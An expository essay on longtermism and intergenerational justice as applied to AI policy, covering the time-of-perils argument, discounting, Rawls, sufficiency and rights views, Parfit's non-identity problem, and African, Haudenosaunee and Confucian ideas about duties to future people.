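The value of reducing risk does become very large if the future soon becomes much safer, an idea known as the time of perils. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% for good. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive if the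 danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Longtermists offer several reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries hold at least 5% of the world's population, so if they came to care about everyone instead of only their own citizens, their reason to prevent extinction would grow at most twentyfold, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is 2,000-fold. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but Thorstad doubts that this spending would keep up with dangerous new technology, or that governments would spend the right amount. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doubts that a small colony on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

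He leaves aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example if a single highly capable system governed the world and managed every other risk. Such a system may be the fastest route to safety, but countries might never be able to remove it from power.

Longtermists can also reply that they don't need to be sure the future will become safer. Even if the safe future described above has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth about 16 centuries. That answers Thorstad's arithmetic, but the result then depends on how likely a very safe future is, and nobody has good evidence about that.

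### Tiny chances and separate people

Suppose you could save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but if you take it, the 1,000 people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill think cases like this are among the most plausible reasons their argument might fail.

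They reply that the chances are not that small for a whole society. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a risk of one in a million. But a donor with $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Heikkinen (2022), in *Evaluating strong longtermism*, proposes treating the view as guidance for states, not individuals. On the same figures, a small state that spent $10 million would have a one-in-ten-million chance, so the argument applies most clearly to governments with very large budgets, such as those of the United States and China.

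Marina Moreno, writing in Intergenerational Justice Review, questions whether we should add up lives at all. She draws on a case by the philosopher John Taurek in which six people will die without a medicine. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each, while the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek asked for whom that would be better. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but no single person loses five lives. On the version of Taurek's view that Moreno considers, we should toss a coin, which gives all six the highest equal chance of survival.

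If numbers do not count in this way, a trillion future people cannot outweigh a child who will die of malaria this year just because there are more of them. Moreno then asks how likely our help is to make a difference to each person, and concludes that this view favours the near and medium term. Emma Curran has also challenged longtermism on these grounds, and her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* is about the complaints future people could make against us.

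Small countries have a reason to like Moreno's view, because anyone who always saves the larger number will put Barbados behind India whenever both need the same help. They will also put everyone now alive behind the people who might live later. But her view is hard to accept when the numbers are very unequal, since tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a billion seems absurd. Moreno replies that people might agree in advance to save the larger group, since each of them would be more likely to be in it. She adds that people alive today could not make the same agreement with future generations, because they already know which group they are in.

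Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would excuse people from duties they seem to have. A single British soldier in the Second World War made almost no difference to any one person's safety, yet many people think he had a duty to fight. They admit in a footnote that their examples do not involve letting identifiable people die. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bednets may be doing something close to that, even if she never learns which children the bednets would have saved.

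### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that people today may be as mistaken about what will help the far future as a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have been. That person might have tried to help us by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have thought to promote science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it is enough for an effort to make AI safer to be more likely to succeed than to backfire, even if we do not know what will happen.

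That is hard to judge. Thorstad points out that some leading figures in the field oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth. AI raises similar problems. If governments allowed only a few companies to hold the most capable models, terrorists would have fewer chances to misuse them, but the people who controlled those companies might gain lasting power over everyone else. Longtermists fear both outcomes, and a larger estimate of the future population would not help them judge which is more likely.

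Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of assumptions that would defeat their argument. They suppose that there will be 100 trillion future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes. Spending $100 would then save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money would save if spent on bednets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable. Such a low risk of catastrophe looks hard to defend, since the median answer in a survey they cite of 352 AI researchers was 5%. The assumption about what $1 billion would achieve is much harder to dismiss, because nobody has measured how many catastrophes that money would prevent.

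Some defenders now distinguish a minimal version of the view from an expansive one, which holds that the far future should guide all or nearly all decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the 2025 collection, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support only the minimal version, which leaves open whether the expansive one is true. They reach no firm conclusion on that question. A government could accept the minimal version and let the far future guide its rules on the most dangerous AI models, while deciding its school budget on other grounds.

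### Legitimacy and democracy

Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose one of the best options, provided that doing so requires only modest sacrifices and no serious wrong. They do not think that a good enough future would justify atrocities. Jordan Walters, in *Longtermism and its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025), asks how much this would demand of us. Funerals in the United States bring in more than $39 billion a year, and a strong longtermist would have trouble explaining why mourners should not spend that money on preventing extinction instead. Walters thinks we also owe something to the dead.

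Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions, such as governments, than for individuals. States have more money and power, and their laws can last for centuries. We also expect officials to be impartial, while we accept that parents favour their own children. However, most voters expect their government to favour its own citizens over foreigners, and Barrett and Schmidt acknowledge that this might count against longtermism.

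They find that putting the far future first conflicts most starkly with legitimacy, meaning a government's right to rule. On common theories, that right comes from the consent of the people, from reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, or from a fair democratic process. A government that put the far future first without its citizens' support could fail all of these tests.

A government might claim emergency powers to protect future generations, for example to take over every AI company. The political theorist Ross Mittiga has argued that states may legitimately use emergency powers when the danger is great enough, and that climate change may qualify. Barrett and Schmidt think most theorists would disagree. They also warn that a permanent emergency could lead to the lasting tyranny that longtermists want to prevent.

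Longtermists can instead try to persuade voters. Extinction would kill today's voters too, and some longtermists think the interests of people now alive are enough to justify most of the measures they want. Barrett and Schmidt cite a survey in which most lawyers and members of the public said the law should protect future people much more than it does. But people who support that general idea may still oppose a particular tax rise or a ban on a popular product.

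A bolder reply is that ignoring future people is undemocratic. If everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it, today's democracies leave out most of the people concerned. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman objects that we do not rule over future people, because they can repeal our laws. His objection may hold for a tax, but nobody could reverse extinction or end the rule of an AI that no one could switch off. The principle also gives a say to foreigners alive now. If an American AI laboratory must consider people born in 2500 because its decisions affect them, it must also consider people in Barbados today.

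Longtermists also have practical reasons to support democracy. Barrett and Schmidt mention an attempt to measure how well governments serve later generations, which found that democracies do considerably better. This does not prove that democracy is the cause, since democracies also tend to be richer. Barrett and Schmidt add that if even experts are poor at predicting the far future, there is less reason to let them make the decisions about it.

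Barrett and Schmidt leave open how much power longtermists should want international bodies to have. Reducing the risk from AI probably requires countries to act together, since a model that one government bans could still be trained elsewhere. But a world authority strong enough to stop dangerous training anywhere could become a tyranny, and people in small countries might no longer have a government that could resist it.

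## Justice between generations in Western political philosophy

Most Western political philosophers who write on justice between generations think that we owe future people certain things, and that once we have provided them we may use the rest of our money and effort as we like. A strong longtermist, by contrast, can always find more to do for the future, because there is always some further chance of making it longer or happier. Philosophers who think the duty is limited disagree about whether we owe future people a decent standard of living, respect for rights or just institutions, and each answer rules out different uses of AI.

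### Just institutions

In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls became the first to give duties to future people a central place in a full theory of justice. He asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be, including which generation they belonged to. Anyone who might live late in history would want earlier generations to have saved something, but that alone gives them no reason to save anything themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Rawls first dealt with this problem by assuming that people cared about their descendants. Later he asked which rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed. If they hope to inherit working courts and fair elections, they cannot choose a rule that lets them leave none behind.

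Rawls's just savings principle requires each generation to save enough to create just institutions where they are lacking and to keep them going. Saving includes passing on knowledge and skills as well as money. Once just institutions are secure, justice no longer requires a society to make its descendants richer, though Rawls thought each generation should pass on at least as much as it received.

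A Rawlsian would object to an AI policy that risked just institutions to speed up growth. Suppose a government lets one company's AI agents run its tax office, police and elections because this would make the country twice as rich by 2060. If there is a real chance that nobody could ever take those powers back, the government is risking the just institutions it owes its descendants for extra wealth it does not owe them. A lower risk would make the policy less reckless, but the government would still not owe them the extra wealth. Rawls's just savings principle does not settle how small a risk to institutions is acceptable, and no government can avoid every such risk.

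The principle may also demand more than Rawls intended. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* argues that people choosing in this way would pick a rule requiring endless economic growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid. If so, a Rawlsian would find it harder to oppose fast AI development that promised growth.

### Enough for a decent life

Supporters of the sufficiency view hold that justice requires, above all, that everyone has enough. On this view, people below that level have a very strong claim to help, while further benefits to people above it matter less or are not a matter of justice at all. Many supporters define "enough" by basic needs such as food, water and shelter. We can be fairly sure that people in 2150 will have these needs, even though we cannot predict what they will want.

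They think this works better across generations than the alternatives. If only equality mattered, a future in which everyone was equally wretched would be acceptable, and it would be a drawback if our descendants were better off than we are. If we always gave extra weight to the worse off, with no cut-off, the living might have to make heavy sacrifices to give each future person a tiny benefit, because there could be so many future people.

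On the sufficiency view, a government must not push future people below the threshold of having enough. It might break this rule if it let AI agents run the water and power supply and stopped training engineers, so that nobody could restore service when the agents failed in 2090. But slower AI development that left people in 2090 half as rich as they might have been would do them no injustice, provided they still had enough. Slower development could be unjust to poor people now if, for example, it delayed a cheap vaccine needed by some people already below the threshold.

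When not everyone can reach the threshold, some sufficientarians would get as many people over it as possible. Suppose 1,000 people have almost enough and another 1,000 are starving, and we can either lift the first group over the threshold or bring the second group halfway to it. Under this rule, we should help the first group and leave the second to starve. Other sufficientarians avoid this result by giving more weight to people further below the threshold.

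Critics call any threshold arbitrary, since a person just above it is hardly better off than a person just below. Hendlin (2014), in *The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational Justice*, adds that fixed thresholds require us to predict far more about future societies and ecosystems than we can. For AI, this is a good objection to any precise threshold for income or education, because nobody knows what people will need in an economy run largely by machines, but it is a weaker objection to a threshold for food and water.

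### Rights that future people will have

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a landowner who leaves a man-trap on his land. Ten years later it maims a five-year-old. The landowner is to blame, even though the child did not exist when he left the trap. Those who hold the rights view similarly argue that future generations, such as people in 2150, will have rights that our actions now can violate.

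Christoph Herrler makes this argument about climate change in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022). He assumes that people with human rights will live on Earth in the future, that our actions can affect those rights, and that these people's basic needs will be much like ours. He also points out that every duty not to harm someone exists before the harm occurs, so a century between the duty and the harm differs from a second only in length.

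Some philosophers reply that having a right means being able to demand or waive something, and people in 2150 can't demand anything from us or waive anything we owe them. On the rival theory, rights protect a person's interests whether or not that person can enforce them. This fits better with how we think about babies, who have rights long before they can demand anything.

The rights view has trouble with dangers that never cause harm. Suppose a laboratory releases a model with a flaw that could cause a disaster in 2150, but engineers find and fix it in 2100. If people have rights only once they exist, the laboratory has violated nobody's rights. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, thinks people like those of 2150 are still wronged at the time of the decision. He argues that future people who are likely enough to exist already have rights, much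 as the dead still have a claim on us to respect their wishes. But he thinks their rights are weaker than those of people alive today, other things being equal.

The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon gives a different reason to object to such dangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argues that anyone who creates or speeds up something that could cause extinction makes people less secure, even if extinction never happens. A company that kept an AI system it could not reliably control would be creating an ongoing danger of this kind.

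Almost anything we do creates some risk to future people, so the rights view also needs a rule about which risks are too great. Herrler uses McKinnon's earlier argument about climate change that when we cannot estimate the chances, we should avoid the option that could turn out worst. That rule is harder to apply to AI, because the worst result of building it may be extinction, but the worst result of not building it could be a pandemic that AI would have stopped.

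### People who would otherwise never have been born

Parfit's non-identity problem casts doubt on whether we can harm distant future people. He illustrated it with a choice between two energy policies, but the problem applies equally to choices about AI.

Suppose a government chooses in 2030 between two policies. The fast policy lets companies put AI agents in charge of power grids immediately, while the careful policy requires years of testing first. The fast policy makes people slightly richer until 2230, when a flaw that the tests would have caught shuts down the grids and thousands of people die.

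The choice also affects who is born. Under the fast policy people take different jobs, move to different cities and meet different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway conceive at different times, from a different egg and sperm, and so have different children. Ordinary policies already have this effect. The European Commission has estimated that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, the European student exchange programme. The differences spread with each generation. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. By 2230 there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the careful policy.

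The people who die in 2230 therefore cannot complain that the careful policy would have been better for them, because under that policy they would never have lived. If their lives were worth living despite the disaster, the fast policy was not worse for them. It was not worse for anyone else either. So if an act can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, the government did nothing wrong.

Now suppose an engineer in 2030 is too lazy to run one safety check, and this causes the same disaster. Skipping one check probably does not change who is born, so the victims would have been better off if he had run it. It would be strange to blame the engineer but not a government that knowingly took the same risk.

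A few philosophers accept that conclusion. Parfit rejected it, because he did not think every wrong needs a victim. He compared two medical programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 cases a year of the same disability. One would treat women who are already pregnant. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they would have different children without the disability. Only the first programme would make any particular child better off, but Parfit thought the two were equally worthwhile. He suggested judging such choices by whether the people who live are worse off than others who might have lived instead.

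Parfit admitted that he could not yet explain why this principle should carry weight, and he applied it only to cases in which the same number of people would live either way. AI policies will probably also change how many people live. We could compare policies by adding up everyone's wellbeing, but then an enormous population with lives barely worth living could count as better than a smaller one with excellent lives, a conclusion Parfit found repugnant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*). Parfit (2017) later argued in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* that being brought into existence can itself be a benefit. The fast policy could then be wrong because it gives future people a smaller benefit than the careful policy would have given to others.

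Other philosophers change the definition of harm. On the threshold view, we harm people if our actions leave them below the level we owe them, even if they would not otherwise have existed. The fast policy then harms anyone it leaves without water or hospital care in 2230. But the threshold view wrongly implies that a thief who steals a millionaire's spare car does not harm him, because he still has far more than enough. Many philosophers would therefore keep the ordinary definition for people who would exist anyway, and add the threshold for those who would not. If both kinds of harm count, people already alive may have a stronger complaint than people in 2230, because a policy can both push them below the threshold and make them worse off than they would have been.

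Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, objects that Parfit ignores what he calls the "insignificant-causal-factors rejoinder", which holds that any one policy is a minor cause among the countless events that help determine who is born. It is therefore odd for a government to claim credit for the existence of its victims, but the rejoinder does not show that the same people would have been born under the careful policy.

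The problem is also less serious for AI than for nuclear waste, because many of the disasters people fear from AI could happen within decades. A child born this year may still be alive in 2100, and no policy can now change which person was born.

### Extinction leaves no later victims

The power-grid case at least has victims in 2230. If AI killed everyone, no later generations would exist to be worse off or have their rights violated. Longtermists can still count the lost future as an enormous loss. People who hold the sufficiency or rights view cannot do so in the same way, because someone who never exists has no rights and cannot fall below a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a sufficiency view may give us no reason to prefer a future full of people with excellent lives to an empty one. Rawls is little help, since he mostly assumed the number of future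 people would stay the same. A permanent AI tyranny is easier to condemn on all three views, because it would have victims in every later generation.

They can still object that extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, but that does not explain what would be bad about an extinction that killed nobody early. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity will end when the people now alive have died of old age. He thinks most of us would lose much of our interest in life, because much of what we value depends on people coming after us. If he is right, the prospect of extinction harms people who are already alive.

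McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, compares Scheffler's prediction with research on climate anxiety. Many young people say that humanity is doomed, but their fear and anger have not generally turned into complete despair. This is a weak test of the prediction because these young people also fear for themselves and their families, and Scheffler's example leaves out those fears.

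The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives each generation a reason to keep it going. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much to our duty to prevent the suffering a climate disaster would bring. McLaughlin also worries that Frick may be favouring one culture's idea of what matters when he explains humanity's value through things like rational thought and scientific knowledge.

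### Discounting money and discounting people

Governments have to compare harms in the future with costs today. Economists usually do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future benefits and harms. Many calculate it with a formula named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate, and δ (delta) is the rate at which we mark down people's wellbeing just because it comes later. *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

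In a dispute over climate change in the 2000s, the British economist Nicholas Stern favoured a discount rate of about 1.4%, while the American economist William Nordhaus favoured about 5.5%. The table shows how the formula produces each rate.

| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| δ: discount on wellbeing | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η: how fast extra money loses value | 1 | 2 |
| *g*: growth per person | 1.3% | 2% |
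| *r*: discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of a harm of 100 in a century | about 25 | about 0.5 |
| The same, using only δ | about 90 | about 23 |

Suppose an AI safety rule would cost $1 billion today and prevent $100 billion of damage in 2126. At a discount rate of 1.4%, that damage counts as about $25 billion today, so the rule is well worth the cost. At 5.5%, it counts as less than half a billion, so the rule looks like a waste of money.

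The ηg part of the formula discounts for rising wealth. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century, and losing $100 will hurt them much less than it would hurt us. That is a good reason to discount their financial losses, but not their deaths, since dying is no less bad for a rich person.

The δ term gives less weight to people who live later. At 1.5% a year, a death in 2126 counts less than a quarter as much as a death today, however rich or poor the victim is. Stern used 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity might die out first, not because later lives matter less.

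Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* also contains a well-known argument against discounting harms merely because they happen later. Nobody thinks that a harm matters less for every yard between us and the victim, and Parfit saw no better reason to discount it for every year. We may have other reasons to give later harms less weight. They may be less likely to happen, for example, or cheaper to compensate, because money invested now will grow. But Parfit thought we should judge each reason separately, because each applies only in some cases. An AI company could not use the compensation argument, for instance, if nobody was going to pay the victims.

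The argument from wealth also fails if AI leaves people poorer. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, with η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, the discount rate would be −0.9%, and a harm of 100 units a century from now would count as about 247 today. An economist who assumes steady growth when assessing a possible AI catastrophe is therefore assuming that the worst outcomes will not happen.

Average growth also hides differences between countries. If people in a poor country each consume $1,500 a year and this grows by 2% a year, they will consume about $11,000 in 2126, still far less than Americans do now. If Americans today were deciding, it would therefore be a mistake to discount these people's losses on the grounds that future people will be richer.

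Parfit accepts that we may give some priority to our own children and fellow citizens, but he denies that this priority applies when we inflict grave harm. The United States could not justify moving nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean on the grounds that the fallout would kill only foreigners. By the same reasoning, it could not justify giving less weight to deaths that its AI companies might cause in Barbados, whether this year or in 2126.

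### Whether rich and poor countries owe the future equally

These theories mostly treat each generation as a single group, but the present generation includes both Americans and Chadians, who may not owe the same to people in 2126.

In his later work on international justice, Rawls thought that societies with just or decent institutions must help poorer ones that cannot yet sustain such institutions, and that this duty ends once they can. On this view, a poor country could concentrate on building its own courts and schools, with help from abroad. On the sufficiency view, a government need not push its people further below the threshold to bring small benefits to later generations. Both views suggest that poor countries may do less for the future, but neither specifies how much less.

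McLaughlin explains that some philosophers would divide the costs of dealing with climate change according to how much each country has contributed to the problem, and others according to how rich each country is now. If these principles were applied to AI, the United States would owe a great deal under either one. China would owe more under the first than under the second, because it is a leading developer but has a much lower income per person than the United States. Portugal would owe very little under the first and considerably more under the second.

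McLaughlin's main concern is what happens when countries do not do their share. Theories of climate justice usually begin with a limit on warming that would keep the world well short of catastrophe, and then divide up the work of staying within it. They rarely address extinction, because it would not be a threat if everyone did their part. But governments have not done enough to stay within those limits. McLaughlin suggests that the risk of extinction or global catastrophe may therefore help to justify forms of protest that would normally be wrong, such as letting down the tyres of large cars. McLaughlin does not say which forms would be justified, and notes the worry that people could use an emergency to excuse objectionable acts.

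McLaughlin writes about climate protesters, but small states could face a similar question about AI. Suppose the United States and China let their companies take risks that the two governments owe it to future people to prevent. Barbados might then be justified in breaking a trade agreement to keep dangerous models out. It is less clear whether Barbados would also have to spend more on AI safety to make up for the richer countries' failure. That seems unfair to Barbadians, but if nobody makes up the difference, people in 2126 will face a greater risk.

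## Future people in African, Indigenous, Asian and religious thought

Western theories of justice between generations usually begin with separate individuals, which makes it hard to explain how people who do not exist yet can have a claim on anyone. Many African, Indigenous, Asian and religious thinkers begin with something that joins the generations, such as a community, a family line or land held in trust. The unborn have a place in it before anyone knows who they will be.

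The table gives one common answer from each of six traditions to three questions. People within each tradition dispute some of these answers.

| Tradition | Why do future people matter? | How far ahead does the duty reach? | Does it extend beyond one's own people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| African communal thought | They share a community with the ancestors and the living | No fixed end | Disputed; some thinkers include other species |
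| Haudenosaunee | Leaders must consider the unborn of the nation | Seven generations, or no stated limit | To nations that accept the Great Law |
| Confucian | They continue the family line | As long as the line lasts | Yes, but family comes first |
| Buddhist | They can suffer | No limit | To every being that can suffer |
| Islamic | God has entrusted the earth to humanity | Until the Last Day | Yes, in most modern accounts |
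| Catholic | God gave the world to everyone | No fixed end | To all people |

### Ancestors, the living and the unborn

In many African societies, people who have died still belong to the community. Kelbessa (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Environment in Africa*, describes a community of the "living dead", the living and the yet-to-be-born. The living owe their ancestors thanks for a usable environment. They cannot return this benefit to the dead directly, so they look after the land for future generations.

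The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu thought that no duty to the ancestors was more pressing than caring for future generations. *Moral Duties towards Future Generations* (Nyamudo, 2026) quotes his remark that "any traditional African would be nonplussed by the debate in Western philosophy" about whether the unborn have rights.

The South African philosopher Kevin Behrens wanted an argument that would also persuade people who do not believe in the presence of ancestors. He kept the ideas that the land belongs to all generations in common and that gratitude to those who preserved it is hollow unless we treat our successors equally well. Gratitude alone would not be enough, because a family that inherits a valley poisoned by an old mine has little to thank its predecessors for. But if the valley also belongs to the family's grandchildren, the family still has to stop the poisoning. Behrens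 thought future people could ask only that we anticipate their basic needs and try to ensure that they can meet them. This is close to the sufficiency view, although he argued for it on different grounds.

Nyamudo starts from Ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". On this account, the unborn have dignity for two reasons: they belong to the community, because its members create them, and they already influence what it does, as when expectant parents set aside clothes and food. The second reason is weaker, because things without dignity, such as an expected flood, also influence what people do.

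Ubuntu also has an internal difficulty in accounting for future people. Many African philosophers hold that a human being becomes a full moral person through good conduct, and the unborn have not done anything yet. Nyamudo replies that they are potential partners in relationships, which may be enough for some versions of the ethic but not for others. Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, divides a communal relationship into sharing a way of life and caring about each other's quality of life. We can care about how people will live in 2150, but we cannot share a way of life with them, and they cannot care for us in return. Mofolo explains in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory* that Metz also asks us to respect any being with the capacity for such relationships. People in 2150 will have that capacity, though they do not have it now.

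How far ahead these duties reach is disputed. Mbonda (2022), in *Thoughts on our Obligations to Future Generations*, writes that in African traditions the chain of generations "extends to infinity", and that he is no less close to great-grandchildren he may never see than to his own sons. In practice, though, his immediate duties are mostly to his children, and he limits what we owe later generations to needs we can foresee.

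The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti argued in 1969 that time in traditional African thought had a long past and hardly any future. He had studied the verb tenses of Kikamba and Gikuyu, two East African languages, and found none that reached more than about two years ahead. *Revisiting John Mbiti's Suspicion of Futurity* (2026), a conference paper, returns to the debate and looks for evidence of the non-linear ideas of time that interested Mbiti in rites of passage from at least three parts of the continent.

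Tenses are poor evidence of what people care about. English uses the same future tense for next Tuesday and the year 3000, and a farmer can save land for her great-grandchildren even if her language has no tense for the distant future. Mbiti himself wrote of rain as a link between past, present and future generations. Still, his claim is a useful warning against assuming that all Africans have always believed in an endless chain of generations.

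### When the living need the savings

Nyamudo imagines a state that has set aside gold for future generations. A storm destroys many citizens' homes, and the state has no other money. Ubuntu would require it to spend the gold on the living, because they could die without help, while the danger to later people is only probable. The survivors can save more gold afterwards, and there will be no future generations unless people now alive survive to have children.

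These are good reasons when the state can replace what it spends. They are weaker when the state can feed people only by ruining soil that will take centuries to recover, because the survivors cannot make up the loss.

Nyamudo does not conclude that poor countries should deal with poverty first and the future later. Even the United States has not ended poverty, so a government that waited to end it first might wait forever. Conserving resources is not enough if the grandchildren of the poor cannot afford them. South Africa could keep plenty of land in good condition and still leave many people in 2080 with nowhere to live. Making land and housing affordable now would help both today's poor and future generations.

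### Ubuntu and its critics

Writers on AI ethics often offer Ubuntu as Africa's alternative to Western individualism. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that it is clear enough or African enough for that role. Ubuntu means different things to different people, and writers began to define it by the saying "a person is a person through other persons" only in the early 1990s. Scholars usually treat it as an ethic of southern Africa, and accounts of "African ethics" often leave out North Africa.

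Yilma looked for Ubuntu in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's had anything similar, a list of concepts including people, the planet, peace and solidarity, but it did not name Ubuntu. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics contains a passage on living in peaceful and interconnected societies. One of the drafters has written that they added it to reflect Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Yilma objects that the passage gives no guidance on how to apply the idea, so a software developer who agrees with it might not know what to change.

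Vagueness may be less of an obstacle than Yilma thinks. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several of its judges relied on Ubuntu, and courts routinely turn broad words such as "dignity" into rules. But nobody has yet done comparable work for AI.

Other critics think admirers of Ubuntu romanticise it. Yilma cites scholars who argue that industry and city life have displaced the small communities in which it made sense, and points to attacks on African migrants in South Africa. Such attacks do not refute the ethic, but they raise the question of who counts as a member of the community. If the unborn matter because they belong to the community, a migrant's unborn children may matter less to people who think the migrant does not belong.

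Feminist critics ask who speaks for the community. According to Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women at the margins, and that debates on sustainable AI ignore African women who farm or care for families near mines and electronic waste dumps. Sanni and Ofana's *Recasting the ontological foundation of ubuntu* (2021) notes that scholars readily present Ubuntu as gender-neutral because it emphasises togetherness, and reconsiders it in light of violence against women in South Africa. If older men decide what the community passes on, women in later generations may inherit good land but have no say over it.

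Mensah and van Wynsberghe keep Ubuntu and use it to describe the environmental damage from AI as a break in the relationship between nature, ancestors, deities and future generations. On their account, a company that puts its waste in an African country because the rules there are weak has failed people it is connected to, even if it has broken no law. Afrika Techno Policy finds this argument forceful but short on detail about how institutions would have to change.

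### The seventh generation

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy joined the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations under a constitution known as the Great Law. Specialists memorised it and passed it on with the help of wampum (belts and strings of shell beads). Parker noted in *The Constitution of the Five Nations* (1916) that the Iroquois had only recently tried to write it down. Estimates of the Great Law's age vary by centuries.

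The written version of the Great Law in the Iroquois Confederacy's *The Iroquois Constitution* instructs leaders to consider the coming generations, including those "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". This clause does not mention the number seven, and Parker's text does not contain the most famous version of the teaching, that every deliberation must consider its effect on the next seven generations. The National Association of Scholars' *Seventh Generation Sustainability* reproduces an account in which an American maker of household products got its name after an employee quoted that sentence as part of the Great Law. Indigenous Corporate Training's *What is the Seventh Generation Principle?* criticizes advertisers for using the idea to sell "everything from dish soap to cars".

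The quotation is doubtful, but the teaching was not invented for marketing. PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865* includes an account of how the Peacemaker, the Confederacy's founder, taught leaders to decide on behalf of seven generations to come. On the same page, Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, describes the unborn as faces coming from beneath the earth. An oral tradition can include teachings that a particular written version leaves out.

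People also count the seven generations differently. If all seven lie ahead, they span 175 years, at 25 years each. The Standing Rock Sioux scholar Vine Deloria Jr. counted from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren, with the living in the middle, which reaches only about 75 years ahead. That period ends before the far future that longtermists discuss, but it includes people whom someone now alive might meet.

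The clause about unborn faces concerns "the future Nation", which appears to leave out everyone else, but outsiders can join the community on the Confederacy's terms. The Great Law, as given in Fordham University's *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations*, opens with the planting of a Tree of Great Peace and includes an invitation to any outside nation that accepts the law to shelter under the tree.

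The Māori philosopher Krushil Watene explains *whakapapa*, roughly "placing in layers", as a network of relationships that includes people, land, ancestors and descendants. Matthias Fritsch draws on Māori and Haudenosaunee ideas for what he calls asymmetrical reciprocity, in which we receive from our ancestors and give in return to our descendants. He also takes up a complaint by some Indigenous scholars that talk of a coming environmental disaster ignores the one colonisation has already brought to their peoples. The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson is sympathetic to such accounts, but in *The Ethics of Intergenerational Relationships* (2020) she asks how Fritsch's models could apply to actual societies.

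### The Confucian family line

The fourth-century BCE Confucian philosopher Mencius said that there were three ways to fail one's parents and that the worst was to have no descendants. In this view, future people matter partly because, if the family line ends, nobody is left to remember the ancestors or make offerings to them.

James Miller, who writes on Daoism in the same anthology as Kelbessa, doubts that this is enough. In his view, Confucianism mainly tells descendants to look after their ancestors, so it may not motivate much concern for the distant future. He thinks Daoism could fill the gap, because Daoists see every life as a passing stage in a process that began long before it and will continue long after. On Marion Hourdequin's reading of early Confucianism, however, people who feel grateful for the care they received will want to care for others, and this forms communities that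 extend backward and forward in time.

Hourdequin thinks that such a community would not need to trade present against future wellbeing, because its members would share a commitment to keeping it going. That seems too hopeful. A loving family can still have to choose between medicine for a grandparent and school fees for a child, and Nyamudo's state faces the same kind of choice with its gold.

Mencius advised a king to respect the elders in his own family and then extend that respect to other people's elders, and to do the same for the young. In the eleventh century Zhang Zai went further and called all people his brothers and sisters. But Confucians generally accept that duties become weaker with distance. Before Mencius, the rival philosopher Mozi had objected that favouring one's own family and state causes wars. He proposed equal concern for everyone, which Mencius later said amounted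 to having no father.

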